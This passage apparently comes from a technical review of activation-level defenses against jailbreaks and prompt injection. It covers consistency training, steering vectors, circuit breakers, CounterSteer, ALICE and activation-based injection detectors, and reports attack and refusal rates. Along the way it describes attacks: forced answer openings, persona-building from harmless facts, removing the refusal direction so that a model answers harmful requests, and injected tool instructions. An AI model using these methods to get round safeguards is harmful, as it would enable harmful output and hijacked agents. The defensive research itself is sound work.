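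Qwen3-8B was tested on two harder versions. The first left the inserted reasoning open so that the model could continue it. The model followed that reasoning for another 342 tokens on average before departing from it, and refused in 95% of cases. The second supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer as well as the reasoning, and the model refused all 82 requests.

This is strong evidence that the refusal doesn't depend on the visible reasoning, but weaker evidence that the model detects the harm, because a model that had become quick to refuse would also pass. Inserting the same sort of reasoning before harmless requests would help distinguish the two explanations.

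### One direction recovered after training

The same researchers then asked what the training had changed. They ran the trained and untrained models on the same jailbreak prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other at the six tokens, and averaged:

d(l) = mean(h_trained(l) − h_untrained(l)), scaled to length 1

If training amounts to a constant shift, adding d to the untrained model should make it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting d from the trained model should undo the defense. Both happened on Qwen3-8B. With d added at a strength of 5, the untrained model refused 61% of jailbreaks and none of the harmless prompts. At a strength of 10, it refused every jailbreak but also 21% of the harmless prompts, and the trained model with d subtracted refused only 1% of jailbreaks.

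So on this model, much of what the training adds is the same for every jailbreak. Although the loss compares each wrapped prompt with its own clean version, training may have added little more than a general push towards refusing.

The result was less clear on other models. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same reversal, but at the strength needed it refused 56% of harmless prompts. On Gemma-4-E4B, adding the direction raised refusals only to 34%, and subtracting it didn't weaken the trained model's defense. GPT-OSS-20B needed a strength of 400 to refuse half the jailbreaks, and the other tests on it produced unusable text. The tests also didn't include a random direction of the same length as a control, though the results in the previous section suggest this is worth having.

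### Matching other parts of the network

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried matching two things other than residual stream activations. The first is the vector inside each MLP, just before the MLP converts it back to the width of the residual stream. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clean and wrapped vectors, which compares their directions. The second is the set of weights that each attention head gives to earlier tokens. Here the loss penalises differences between the clean and wrapped runs.

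On held-out multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, averaged over five models, matching attention left about 2% of the original bias, matching activations 4%, matching MLP vectors 19% and output training 78%. This gap is hard to reconcile with the tie that Irpan and colleagues found. Gautam and colleagues' settings for output training may have been too weak, since it did nothing for Gemma 3 4B on MMLU questions, where Irpan and colleagues had raised resistance from 62% to 74%. On a separate set of sycophancy questions, every method left the model agreeing with the user around 80% of the time.

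The trained models defend poorly against jailbreaks. The best method, matching attention, lowered average attack success on ClearHarm from 35% to 27%. On Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything, it raised attack success from 6% to 27%. The paper's jailbreak figures for activation training are best ignored, because they are identical to those for output training and another table marks that test as not run.

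Training on any one of the three internal targets also lowers the losses of the other two, and all three shift the residual stream in similar directions. To test whether this shift matters, Gautam and colleagues patched one middle-layer activation from a trained Gemma 3 4B into the untrained model, on questions where only the trained model had resisted the hint. This recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. Output training also works by shifting the residual stream, but in a different direction.

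### Where matching internal states fails

The same paper covers several threats for which activation-level methods do badly, and the reasons are informative.

**Forced openings.** Kwon observed that the clean and attacked prompts have identical activations up to the point where the answer starts. The loss is therefore zero before training begins, and the model has nothing to learn from. Gautam and colleagues measured how much a forced opening raises compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 52 points without training and 50 after activation training. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 36 to 80 points, presumably because of something else in the training, since a loss of zero can't train a model to comply. Output training reduced both increases to zero.

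The apparent contradiction with the inserted-reasoning test, where activation training did so well, comes from a difference in training pairs. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell trained on rewritten requests, which do change the prompt's activations, and resistance to a forced opening was a side effect. Gautam and colleagues tried to train this resistance directly from forced openings. They also saw a milder side effect when matching MLP vectors on sycophancy data, which cut the effect of forced openings on Gemma from 52 to 34 points.

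**Borrowed personas.** An attacker can list harmless facts about a person, such as a birthplace and a favourite food, until the model answers as that person. With 32 facts about a villain, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model adopted the identity 93% of the time, and its answers to moral questions scored 11 out of 100. Gautam and colleagues trained the model on 200 examples about Hitler and tested it on 44 figures. After output training, the model adopted none of their identities, and its score rose to 100 for every figure.

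Matching MLP vectors also stopped every adoption, but it damaged the answers for harmless figures such as Einstein and Mozart. Their average score had been 90, and afterward all twenty scored exactly 60, which suggests that the model gave much the same answer each time. Activation training was erratic. It stopped the model from adopting the personas of Hitler and Saddam Hussein in any trial, but the model still adopted Attila's persona in every trial.

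**Long conversations.** Gemma models start to produce distressed text when a user keeps rejecting their answers. After 20 rejections on ordinary chat prompts, a judge rated 62% of Gemma 3 27B's replies as highly distressed. Activation training raised this to 90%, and output training lowered it to zero. Here the wrapped prompt is a whole conversation and the clean one is a single question, so most of the tokens have no counterpart to match. (The paper adds that this output training made jailbreaks more successful, from 49% to 87%. An appendix gives the same two numbers as refusal rates, which would mean the opposite.)

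**Known triggers.** Some developers train on harmful data under a special system prompt, hoping to confine the bad behaviour to that prompt. For one such dataset, restoring the prompt later brought back misaligned answers 29–40% of the time. Output training on fewer than 200 pairs reduced this rate to nearly zero and mostly worked for paraphrases of the prompt too. Unlike the victim of a planted backdoor, the developers knew the trigger.

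In a summary on LessWrong, Gautam and colleagues recommend matching internal states when every wrapped token has a clean counterpart, and using output training when the problem develops as the model writes its answer. The advice seems sensible, although their jailbreak results give it little support.

Both kinds of training also assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, consistency training spreads the bad behaviour. According to Gautam and colleagues, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) showed that this can reinforce misalignment a model already has. To guard against this, Irpan and colleagues discarded every pair in which the model had answered the plain harmful request.

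### Training on agent traces

*Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* applies the idea to agents that call tools. Its method, ALICE, trains on pairs of traces, which are records of an agent's steps. According to memo-ozdincer's release page, *ALICE adapters*, each pair has an attacked trace and a benign one that differ only in the injected instruction. Training adjusts a small set of added weights in the middle layers so that the attacked run's activations move toward those of the benign run.

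Unlike the methods above, which correct the last few tokens of the prompt, ALICE corrects the tokens that the agent writes, where it decides which tool to call and with what arguments. The developer also builds the clean twin in advance, so training can use a reference that a defender can't reconstruct from an attacked file.

On AgentDojo, with 13 kinds of attack against Llama-3.3-70B, ALICE lowered the average attack success rate from 14.04% to 0.31%. Under attack, the agent completed 41.7% of the user's tasks, compared with 43.9% before ALICE. Without any attack, completed tasks fell from 59.9% to 53.6%, a loss of about one in ten of the tasks the agent used to complete. This loss would affect every user, and the large majority of users are not under attack.

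The release covers six Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On the five smaller ones, attacks succeeded at most 0.6% of the time in every test.

The same project trained a second adapter, ODILE, replacing the benign twin with a target that the release page labels "orthogonalize / strict-deny". ODILE also stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent's ability to finish the user's task under attack collapsed. This is the closest thing to a matched control for a trained transplant, and it suggests that either target blocks the injection but only the benign one lets the agent carry on with useful work.

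## How does a transplant compare with a fixed steering vector?

A steering vector avoids the second run, as training does, but without changing the model's weights. The developer runs clean and wrapped prompts in advance, averages the differences between their activations, and adds this average to the model's activations on every later input.

### Averaging the shift

Suppose a developer has n wrapped prompts and the clean version of each. For prompt i, a full transplant moves the activation by

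d_i = h_clean,i − h_wrapped,i

A steering vector v replaces these separate shifts with their mean:

v = (d_1 + … + d_n) / n

h' = h + λv

If one vector has to serve every prompt, the mean is the best choice by a common standard. For any candidate u, the average squared distance between the steered states and the clean ones at λ = 1 is mean |d_i − u|². Its derivative is −2 · mean(d_i − u), which is zero only when u = v. The squared distance that remains is then

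mean |d_i − v|² = mean |d_i|² − |v|²

So averaging loses little if the shifts are nearly the same. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel, leaving v close to zero, and steering does almost nothing.

The table shows two wrapped prompts and a harmless prompt with no wrapper. The wrapped prompts need shifts of (−2, 4) and (2, 2), so v, their average, is (0, 3).

| Prompt | State | Clean state | State after adding v | Distance from clean, before | Distance from clean, after |
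|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wrapped prompt | (4, 1) | (2, 5) | (4, 4) | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Second wrapped prompt | (3, 2) | (5, 4) | (3, 5) | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Harmless prompt | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 7) | 0 | 3 |

A full transplant would reach the clean state in every row. The vector brings both wrapped prompts closer to their clean states without reaching either, and the average squared distance falls from 14 to 5. A defender who can't tell which inputs carry an attack has to add the vector to all of them, and this pushes the harmless prompt 3 units away from its clean state. A transplant would leave that prompt's state unchanged, because its clean version is the prompt itself.

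In return, the defender doesn't need a reference at run time, so there is no need to construct a clean prompt, run a second pass or align tokens. The edit takes one addition per token. Averaging also removes most of the topic of any single training prompt, so the vector brings in little unwanted content.

A developer can check beforehand whether the shifts agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between each difference and the resulting vector. In the example, this is 0.89 for the first prompt and 0.71 for the second. In that study, datasets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer inputs on which the vector pushed behaviour the wrong way.

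The training prompts also have to resemble the text the developer wants to steer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), vectors from demonstration prompts transferred poorly to the model's own working on a state-tracking task, so the researchers estimated new vectors from that working.

Some methods fall between a fixed vector and a transplant. Linear Activation Transport, or LinearAcT, fits a straight line for each number in the activation, predicting the clean value from the wrapped one:

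clean value ≈ ω · wrapped value + β

If ω is 1, the best β is the mean difference, which is the steering vector. Any other ω makes the shift depend on the input. *IDEEA* (2026) also criticises fixed vectors for ignoring the input, and chooses the direction by matching the input's activation to clusters. Using a single cluster would produce a fixed vector, while using a separate cluster for every prompt would be close to a transplant. But both methods learn their shifts from earlier prompts, so they can only estimate what a new prompt's clean state would have been.

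### From single pairs to circuit breakers

The earliest of these methods is Activation Addition. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), it subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another and adds the result at one token position. Its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), averages this difference over many pairs of prompts and adds the vector at every token the model generates.

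In 2023, Andy Zou, Long Phan and colleagues introduced the term representation engineering for reading and controlling concepts such as honesty through a model's activations. They found that the Vicuna model could still distinguish harmful from harmless instructions when a jailbreak surrounded them, which suggested that a jailbreak may succeed without hiding the harm from the model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery point out in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) that they tested only two kinds of jailbreak on one model.

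Arditi and colleagues followed in 2024 with the refusal direction. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, then removing it from the residual stream,

h' = h − (h·r)r

makes a safety-trained model answer harmful requests. Adding it can make the model refuse harmless ones. For defense, this direction has a drawback that v lacks. It comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so adding it pushes every input towards refusal. The vector v comes from comparing two versions of the same request, and ideally it cancels the wrapper and leaves the model to judge the request.

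Circuit breakers, also from 2024, apply a related idea in training. The loss has two parts:

L = c_s · max(0, cos(h_0(harmful), h_θ(harmful))) + c_r · |h_0(harmless) − h_θ(harmless)|

Here h_0 is the original model's activation and h_θ is the trained model's. The first part of the loss falls as the angle between them on harmful content increases to 90 degrees. The second part keeps h_θ close to h_0 on harmless text. Activation consistency training pulls a bad state towards a particular good one, whereas circuit breakers only push it away from its original direction. A model trained with circuit breakers may therefore produce gibberish instead of a refusal.

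Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, trained circuit breakers on four models. The fluency score fell below 4 out of 100 on three of them, but the researchers measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, where the method disrupts the output by design. A fairer criticism is that it damaged ordinary instruction-following. The two Gemma models lost 19 and 46 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about the form of its answer. The researchers also trained for longer than the original recipe, so the method's inventors might have got better results.

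### Jailbreak vectors

Ball and colleagues built their vectors from the pairs used in the derivation. For each type of jailbreak, they ran the same harmful requests with and without the wrapper, took the difference at the last token of the instruction, and averaged over 282 requests. They defined the difference as wrapped minus clean, so they subtracted the vector, whereas the formula above adds it.

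They wanted to know whether different jailbreaks work in the same way. If so, a vector from one type should stop the others. They tested each vector on jailbreaks that had succeeded, 20 of each type for most models, so the attack success rate without steering is 100%. The table gives the average rate after steering. The middle column is for jailbreak vectors with the harm direction removed, which is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests.

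| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Same vectors without the harm direction | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

These vectors stopped nearly all of the attacks on most models, including types of attack they weren't fitted on. A vector from role-play prompts worked against strings of optimised nonsense, and vice versa. This helps with the problem of building a reference, because a vector from wrappers the developer wrote can work against a wrapper that nobody knows how to remove.

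Random vectors also stopped between 15% and 43% of the attacks, so the control matters here as it did for Tai's patches. But the gap between the jailbreak vectors and random ones is far larger than the gap Tai found. The jailbreak vectors mostly produced direct refusals, while random ones sometimes produced answers unrelated to the question.

On most of the models, the vectors lost much of their power without the harm direction. A large part of what they restore therefore seems to be the signal that the request is harmful, which the wrapper had suppressed. MPT is an exception, and its jailbreak vectors had little to do with the harm direction in the first place. (The middle column gives the same figure for the two newest Llama models. In the paper even the standard deviations are identical, so one of them may be a copying error.)

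Ball and colleagues call the vectors a promising defense, but they didn't tune them for that use. Subtracting the vectors lowered MMLU scores by up to 2.8 points on the Vicuna models and MPT, by up to 5 on the Llama models, and by 16 on Qwen. It also stopped nearly every attack on Qwen, so a lower strength might have been enough for that model. Ball and colleagues measured the difference at a single token but subtracted it at every token, including those of the answer, and their derivation doesn't guarantee that it fits the other tokens.

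### Shifting only some features

Shifting less of the activation is one way to limit the damage. Assogba and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token, and then converts the list back into an activation. Their autoencoders have about 65,000 to 131,000 features.

Their method, CC-Delta, first finds the words of the harmful request inside the wrapped prompt. It averages each feature over those words, with and without the wrapper, and takes the difference. It then uses statistical tests to discard features that don't shift consistently across 2,020 pairs of prompts. It also discards features that differ in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect the wrapper's formatting. CC-Delta ranks the remaining features by how large and steady their shift is, and adds the average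 shift to the top few dozen or few hundred.

This sounds quite different from a steering vector, but for fixed settings it reduces to one. The autoencoder converts features back into an activation by multiplying them by a fixed matrix W and adding a constant. If Δ holds the average shifts, m is 1 for each selected feature and 0 for the rest, and α is the strength, then

h' = h + αW(m ⊙ Δ)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The last term is the same for every token, so the developer can compute it once and discard the autoencoder. The autoencoder's only role is to choose a better vector.

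The next table gives safety scores against twelve jailbreaks, seven of which were not used to train CC-Delta. A score of 100 would mean the model gave no harmful help. For CC-Delta and CAA, the table shows scores at the safest setting that lowered no measure of utility by more than 10 points. The last column gives scores when a written reminder to behave responsibly comes before the prompt.

| Model | No defense | CC-Delta | CAA | Written reminder |
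|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 |

CC-Delta beat CAA on every model, though by very little on Gemma 2 9B. Its gains were modest, and on Llama a few sentences of text did better with no measurable drawback. CC-Delta lowered IFEval scores by 7 to 9 points at these settings. With no limit on the loss of utility, it reached a safety score of about 99 on all four models, but fluency fell to between 0 and 20, so the high safety scores were largely due to incoherent output.

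The jailbreaks weakened all 25 top-ranked features on Llama, and only six fired at all with a wrapper present. This fits the idea that the attack removes something a clean state could restore. It is less clear what the attack removes, since the third-ranked feature's automatic label is about musicians.

When Assogba and colleagues computed an ordinary steering vector from the request's words alone, raising its strength no longer improved safety, which is discouraging for narrow edits to the full activation. They suspect that the wrapper's tokens hold information the vector needs.

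Both groups compared their vectors with random vectors, other steering methods, training and written instructions, but not with a separate transplant for each prompt. They had a clean version of the prompts they tested, so they could have run that comparison and measured directly how much averaging loses.

### How CounterSteer finds its direction

Unlike the methods above, CounterSteer, Russinovich's defense for agents, compares two cases that both contain an attack. The model follows the attack in one and resists it in the other, so the reference state comes from a model that has read the injection and ignored it. In principle, a model moved towards that state can still detect the injection, unlike one that receives a transplant from a run without the injection.

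Russinovich fits the direction separately for each model, in five steps:

1. Collect episodes with injected instructions, varying how much authority each instruction claims, its voice, the action it requests and whether the user has told the agent to obey the document.
2. At each layer, average the activations over the injected text in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Centre the data beforehand so that the topic of an episode can't affect the result.
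3. Rank the candidate directions. A good one comes out similar when fitted on separate parts of the data, and still separates the groups at a level of claimed authority that the fit has not seen.
4. Test whether the direction causes the behaviour. Subtracting it on held-out attacks should make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it should make the model follow more.
5. Refit the direction and find a strength at which the agent still does its work.

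The fourth step is the strictest, because a direction can track a behaviour without controlling it. On one model, a direction associated with prohibitions separated held-out attacks cleanly, but about 30% of those attacks succeeded with or without steering. Steering with a direction that separates the user's text from tool output also had no effect on Qwen3-30B, though it did affect attacks on gpt-oss-20b.

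On four models, adding the directions that passed raised attack success, and subtracting them lowered it. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, adding the direction raised it from 13.5% to 55.8%. On Gemma-4-31B, every test attack already succeeded, so adding the direction couldn't raise the rate, and only the subtraction result counts as evidence.

In use, CounterSteer changes every token of every tool result during prompt processing:

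h' = |h| · (h − ασd) / |h − ασd|

Here d is the direction, with length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the fitting data along it, and α is the strength. The fraction restores the activation's original length. For example, if h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and ασ = 3, subtraction gives (0, 4), and rescaling then gives (0, 5).

Yu and colleagues' edit, described earlier, changes only the part of an activation that exceeds the benign average. CounterSteer applies the same subtraction to harmless tokens too. Its steering strengths range from 5 to 12 standard deviations at each of three layers, so the steered states are probably well outside the range that ordinary text produces.

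### What CounterSteer achieves

Russinovich tested CounterSteer on single-turn tasks with injected text and on 180 cases from AgentDojo. A case counts as compromised if the agent makes the attacker's tool call or puts the attacker's value into a legitimate call. Where a model faced several single-turn attack sets, the table gives the range. The last column shows the number of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the agent completed with the defense on, as a share of the number it completed with the defense off.

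| Model | Single-turn attack success, undefended | Defended | AgentDojo compromised, undefended | Defended | Ordinary tasks retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% | 0–13.5% | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% | 0–17.3% | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% | 0–3.8% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81% | 1.9% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

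These are strong results for a fixed vector. The largest model tested, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 106 billion parameters, far more than most models in this literature. The Llama row is less informative than the others because that model completes only about a quarter of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and the same weakness makes it hard to hijack.

In 36 of the 180 AgentDojo cases, the user tells the agent to act on whatever a document says. The only attacks that still worked on gpt-oss-20b were among these cases. In the other 144, the defense cut the attack success rate from 39% to zero. One would expect this from an edit that makes the model treat retrieved text as data, since such an edit can't help when the user has asked the model to treat that text as instructions.

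On AgentDyn, a benchmark with harder and more open-ended tasks, the compromise rate fell from 39.3% to 3.1% on gpt-oss-20b and from 48.2% to 2.1% on Qwen3-30B. GLM-4.5-Air lost more performance here than on AgentDojo, retaining only 78.8% of its ordinary level. All of these figures are for attacks that were not designed against CounterSteer. Adaptive attacks are discussed later.

### What the always-on edit costs

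The edit costs essentially no time. Prompt processing on gpt-oss-20b took 0.181 seconds with it and 0.182 without.

The measured loss of quality depends on the scoring rules. The figure for gpt-oss-20b is 94.4% if answers with unusual space or dash characters can still count as correct, and 85.2% under the benchmark's original rules. Allowing these characters seems fair because steering had caused the model to write some required phrases with a narrow non-breaking space, which a user would hardly notice.

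Reasoning about the steered text suffers more. Russinovich presented exam questions as if they were tool results, so the edit covered them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, stayed at 91.2%, but MMLU fell from 81.0% to 70.2% and IFEval from 67.2% to 52.0%. On MMLU, the model did worse only when the right answer wasn't the first option. An agent comparing several offers in a retrieved document might make similar mistakes. The drop on IFEval, which tests instruction following, is less surprising because the edit is meant to stop the model from obeying text in that position.

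Much of this loss in performance may come from disturbing the activations at all. In an earlier set of AgentDojo runs, the fitted direction lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 14.5 points, and two random directions of the same size lowered it by 21.8 and 27.3. The fitted direction also did better on one set of attacks, where 2.6% succeeded, compared with 19.1% for a random direction. But results for other random directions ranged from very good to very bad, and there were too few of them for a permutation test to reach conventional significance.

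The strength also has to be right. In one set of attacks that change an argument in a legitimate tool call, 9.6% succeeded at the chosen strength and 59.6% at four fifths of it. At half strength, 92.3% succeeded, more than the 80.8% with no defense. These figures come from only 52 development samples, but a developer who lowered the strength to get better answers could lose most of the protection.

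Russinovich also reports a failed attempt to improve the defense. A modified version was clearly better on the development data, letting through 6.3% of attacks on one set against 12.6% for the original. On held-out data, however, the modified version let through 16.7% and the original 4.2%. Tai's audits showed the same danger in choosing a patch by its score on the selection examples.

### Damage to neighbouring requests

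PatchBench tests for damage on the requests closest to an attack. To build it, Canesse and colleagues ran 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak collections on eight open models. They selected 50 clear failures per model from the harmful answers and tested each failure together with its 29 neighbours.

They compared four steering methods on four of the models:

- AST adds the same refusal vector to every prompt.
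- CAST adds that vector only when the activation resembles those of unsafe prompts.
- AdaSteer sets the strength for each prompt from its position along a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction.
- AlphaSteer computes a separate vector for each prompt from the prompt's own activation.

AlphaSteer comes closest to avoiding the problem in the worked example, where the vector moved a harmless prompt that needed no change. Its edit is

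h' = h + λMPh

The projection P removes the directions that harmless training prompts use, and a learned matrix M turns what is left into a push towards refusal. If the harmless prompts all lie along the first of two coordinates, P turns a harmless prompt at (5, 0) into (0, 0), so the edit does nothing. P turns a harmful prompt at (3, 2) into (0, 2), which M can convert into the refusal direction. The edit leaves a new harmless prompt unchanged only if it resembles the ones in training.

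The table shows the share of harmful prompts (the original failure and its harmful variants) that each model refused, the share of harmless neighbours that it answered, and the change in MMLU accuracy.

| Model and method | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| Llama 8B, AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
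| Llama 8B, AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| Llama 8B, AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| Gemma 4B, no steering | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| Gemma 4B, AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.20 |
| Gemma 4B, CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4B, AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.00 |
| Gemma 4B, AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.20 |

CAST is the clearest example of how a general exam can miss a drop in answers to harmless requests. It lowered Llama's MMLU score by 0.07 points and Gemma's by 0.52, but the share of harmless neighbours they answered fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points. This is probably because exam questions rarely trigger CAST's condition, while requests that resemble an attack often do. AlphaSteer showed the opposite pattern on Gemma, losing only 4 points on the harmless neighbours but more than 10 on MMLU, so a developer needs both tests.

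The methods did this damage even though Canesse and colleagues had tuned them on prompts of the same kinds, including harmless neighbours. On Llama, AlphaSteer mostly refused harmless requests with the same structure as the original, whereas AdaSteer refused many that shared only its alarming words. The ranking of the methods also doesn't carry over to larger models. On Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, AST let the model answer 94.5% of the harmless neighbours and AlphaSteer only 74.8%, although AlphaSteer also blocked more of the harmful prompts.

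The paper calls all four methods activation patching, but they are steering methods, so the figures don't measure the collateral damage of a true transplant. That damage might well be smaller, because the model would normally answer a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one in its trusted run too, and the transplant would then have no refusal to carry over.

A transplant might also repair fewer failures. In both examples printed in the paper, the model answers a plainly worded harmful request, one about chemical weapons and one about silencing a pistol. Neither request has a wrapper to remove, so the model would give the same harmful answer in the trusted run. A steering vector can still help here, because its push towards refusal comes from other prompts.

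## Is it better to detect the attack than to repair the run?

A transplant removes the difference between a trusted run and a suspect run. A defender can instead measure the difference and treat an unusual one as a sign of attack. Detection doesn't change the suspect run, so it can't erase the useful part of an email or carry over an unwanted refusal. But the defender still has to decide what to do when the detector flags an attack.

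### Classifying the difference

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, detected injected text in this way, in four steps:

1. Run the model on the user's instruction alone and record the last token's activation, h_ref.
2. Run it on the instruction and the external data together, and record the last token's activation, h.
3. Subtract h_ref from h.
4. Give the difference to a probe, which decides whether the data contained an instruction.

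Both prompts end with the same request to list the tasks that the model is about to carry out, so the last tokens match. The probe computes

score = w · (h − h_ref) + b

where training sets w and b, and a positive score means an attack. The transplant uses the same difference with the sign reversed. In the earlier example, h = (4, 1) and h_ref = (2, 5), so the difference is (2, −4). Suppose a harmless document would have moved the state only to (3, 5), a difference of (1, 0). A probe with w = (0, −1) and b = −2 gives the attack a score of 2 and the harmless document a score of −2.

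The run without the data was a poor source for a transplant, but it works well as a reference for a detector because the model still answers from the suspect run.

Abdelnabi and colleagues built their training set by pairing user questions with Wikipedia paragraphs and inserting an extra task, such as a trivia question, into some of the paragraphs. The training set had no jailbreaks or malicious requests, but the test set had both, along with coding tasks, longer documents and prompts in which the user asks for two things at once. They report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

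*Get my drift?*, presented at an IEEE security conference in April 2025, reported an AUC of at least 0.99 for detecting attacks from the best layer of each of six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The first layer reached only 0.62–0.83. In one control, the clean paragraphs contained the same questions as the attacked ones, but phrased as part of the text ("you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?"). On the smallest model, the early layers then did little better than chance, but the AUC was still about 0.99 from the middle layers on. The states in later layers therefore differ depending on whether a question is put to the model or merely mentioned in the text.

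The detector did less well on a private test set with very long documents, other languages and tool use, scoring 0.934 against 0.959 for a commercial text classifier. Retraining the detector on similar data raised its score to 0.989.

Harmless text that is full of instructions is also harder to distinguish from an attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model summarise ordinary chat logs and measured how far its state moved, using a second version of the detector that outputs a distance. Clean documents averaged 0.55, attacked ones 1.57 and the chat logs 1.15. Firmly instructing the model to ignore any requests in the logs lowered their average to 0.54. The distance was about the same whether or not the model obeyed the injection, so the detector shows that the model has read an instruction, but not whether it will follow it.

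### AEGIS

Many newer detectors do without the trusted run and read the suspect run alone. AEGIS, which Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, introduced, looks for a direction that separates injected instructions from ordinary data:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_I − μ_K)

Here μ_I is the average activation for inputs with an injected instruction, μ_K is the average for inputs without one, and Σ describes how the activations with instructions vary. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to coordinates that change with an instruction's wording. For example, suppose the two averages differ by 2 in each of two coordinates, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 1. Then w is proportional to (0.5, 2), so the steadier coordinate gets four times as much weight.

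AEGIS measures each new input along such a direction at several layers, starting from the middle of the model. It converts each measurement into standard deviations from the benign average, adds them up, and raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues needed only 400 examples to fit the directions.

They tested eight attacks on seven kinds of language task, such as spam detection and summarization. Five of the attacks use handwritten tricks, including commands to ignore the context and fake signs that the original task is finished. The other three use strings that an algorithm has optimised. On Qwen3-4B, AEGIS missed at most 0.21% of any attack and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. (The paper's text puts the false-alarm rate at 0.29%, but its results table lists 0.0290, and only 2.9% fits the accuracy figures.)

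Because attacks are rare, even a 2.9% false-positive rate would make most alarms false. If 100 of every 10,000 documents contain an attack, AEGIS would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 287 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so roughly three out of four alarms would be false.

The results also depend on how many layers are added up. On Llama-3.1-8B, using three layers gave false alarms on 1.2% of harmless inputs and missed up to 22% of an attack's inputs, while using seven gave false alarms on 2.0% and missed at most 4%.

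Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee for a version in which each layer votes. If each of L layers wrongly votes for an alarm on a share β of harmless inputs, and an alarm needs Γ votes, then

false-alarm rate ≤ exp(−2L(Γ/L − β)²)

With four votes out of seven and β = 0.1, the bound is about 4.5%. But it assumes that the layers err independently. Neighbouring layers read much of the same residual stream, so they will often be wrong on the same inputs. The main results also come from adding scores rather than counting votes.

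The comparison with other detectors is less useful than AEGIS's own figures. Another detector, PIShield, flagged 82% of harmless inputs, but Chen and colleagues had trained it on a small sample instead of its usual 20,000 examples. They say it comes close to AEGIS when trained on the full data. The harmless inputs were also ordinary language-task text, which rarely looks like an injection.

### Position and formatting as shortcuts

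In October 2026, Kale and Vishwanath showed how much the choice of harmless examples matters. Researchers usually train and test an injection probe for agents by comparing moments just after the agent has read an injection with other moments from attacked runs. The two groups also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read.

To test how well such differences alone could identify an injection, Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers that describe only the conversation's position and the lengths of its texts. The classifier used neither the model's activations nor the wording of the injection. In applications it had trained on, its AUC was 0.96–0.98 across six open models, close to the 0.97–1.00 of probes that use activations.

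They then tested the probes on three kinds of harder harmless cases: the attack's clean twin, described earlier; a look-alike, which was a notice in the same formatted block that the attacker used; and an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes among the harmless examples. The table gives the median share of each kind of case that the probes flagged at the default threshold.

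| What the agent has just read | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without its formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

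The standard probes flagged nearly every look-alike, so a high score in the usual test is weak evidence that a probe detects the attack itself. They did partly detect the attack, ranking it above its clean twin with an AUC of 0.87. Adding clean twins to the training data removed most of the probes' reliance on position, and adding look-alikes removed most of their reliance on formatting. But the better-trained probes missed many plainly worded attacks in new applications.

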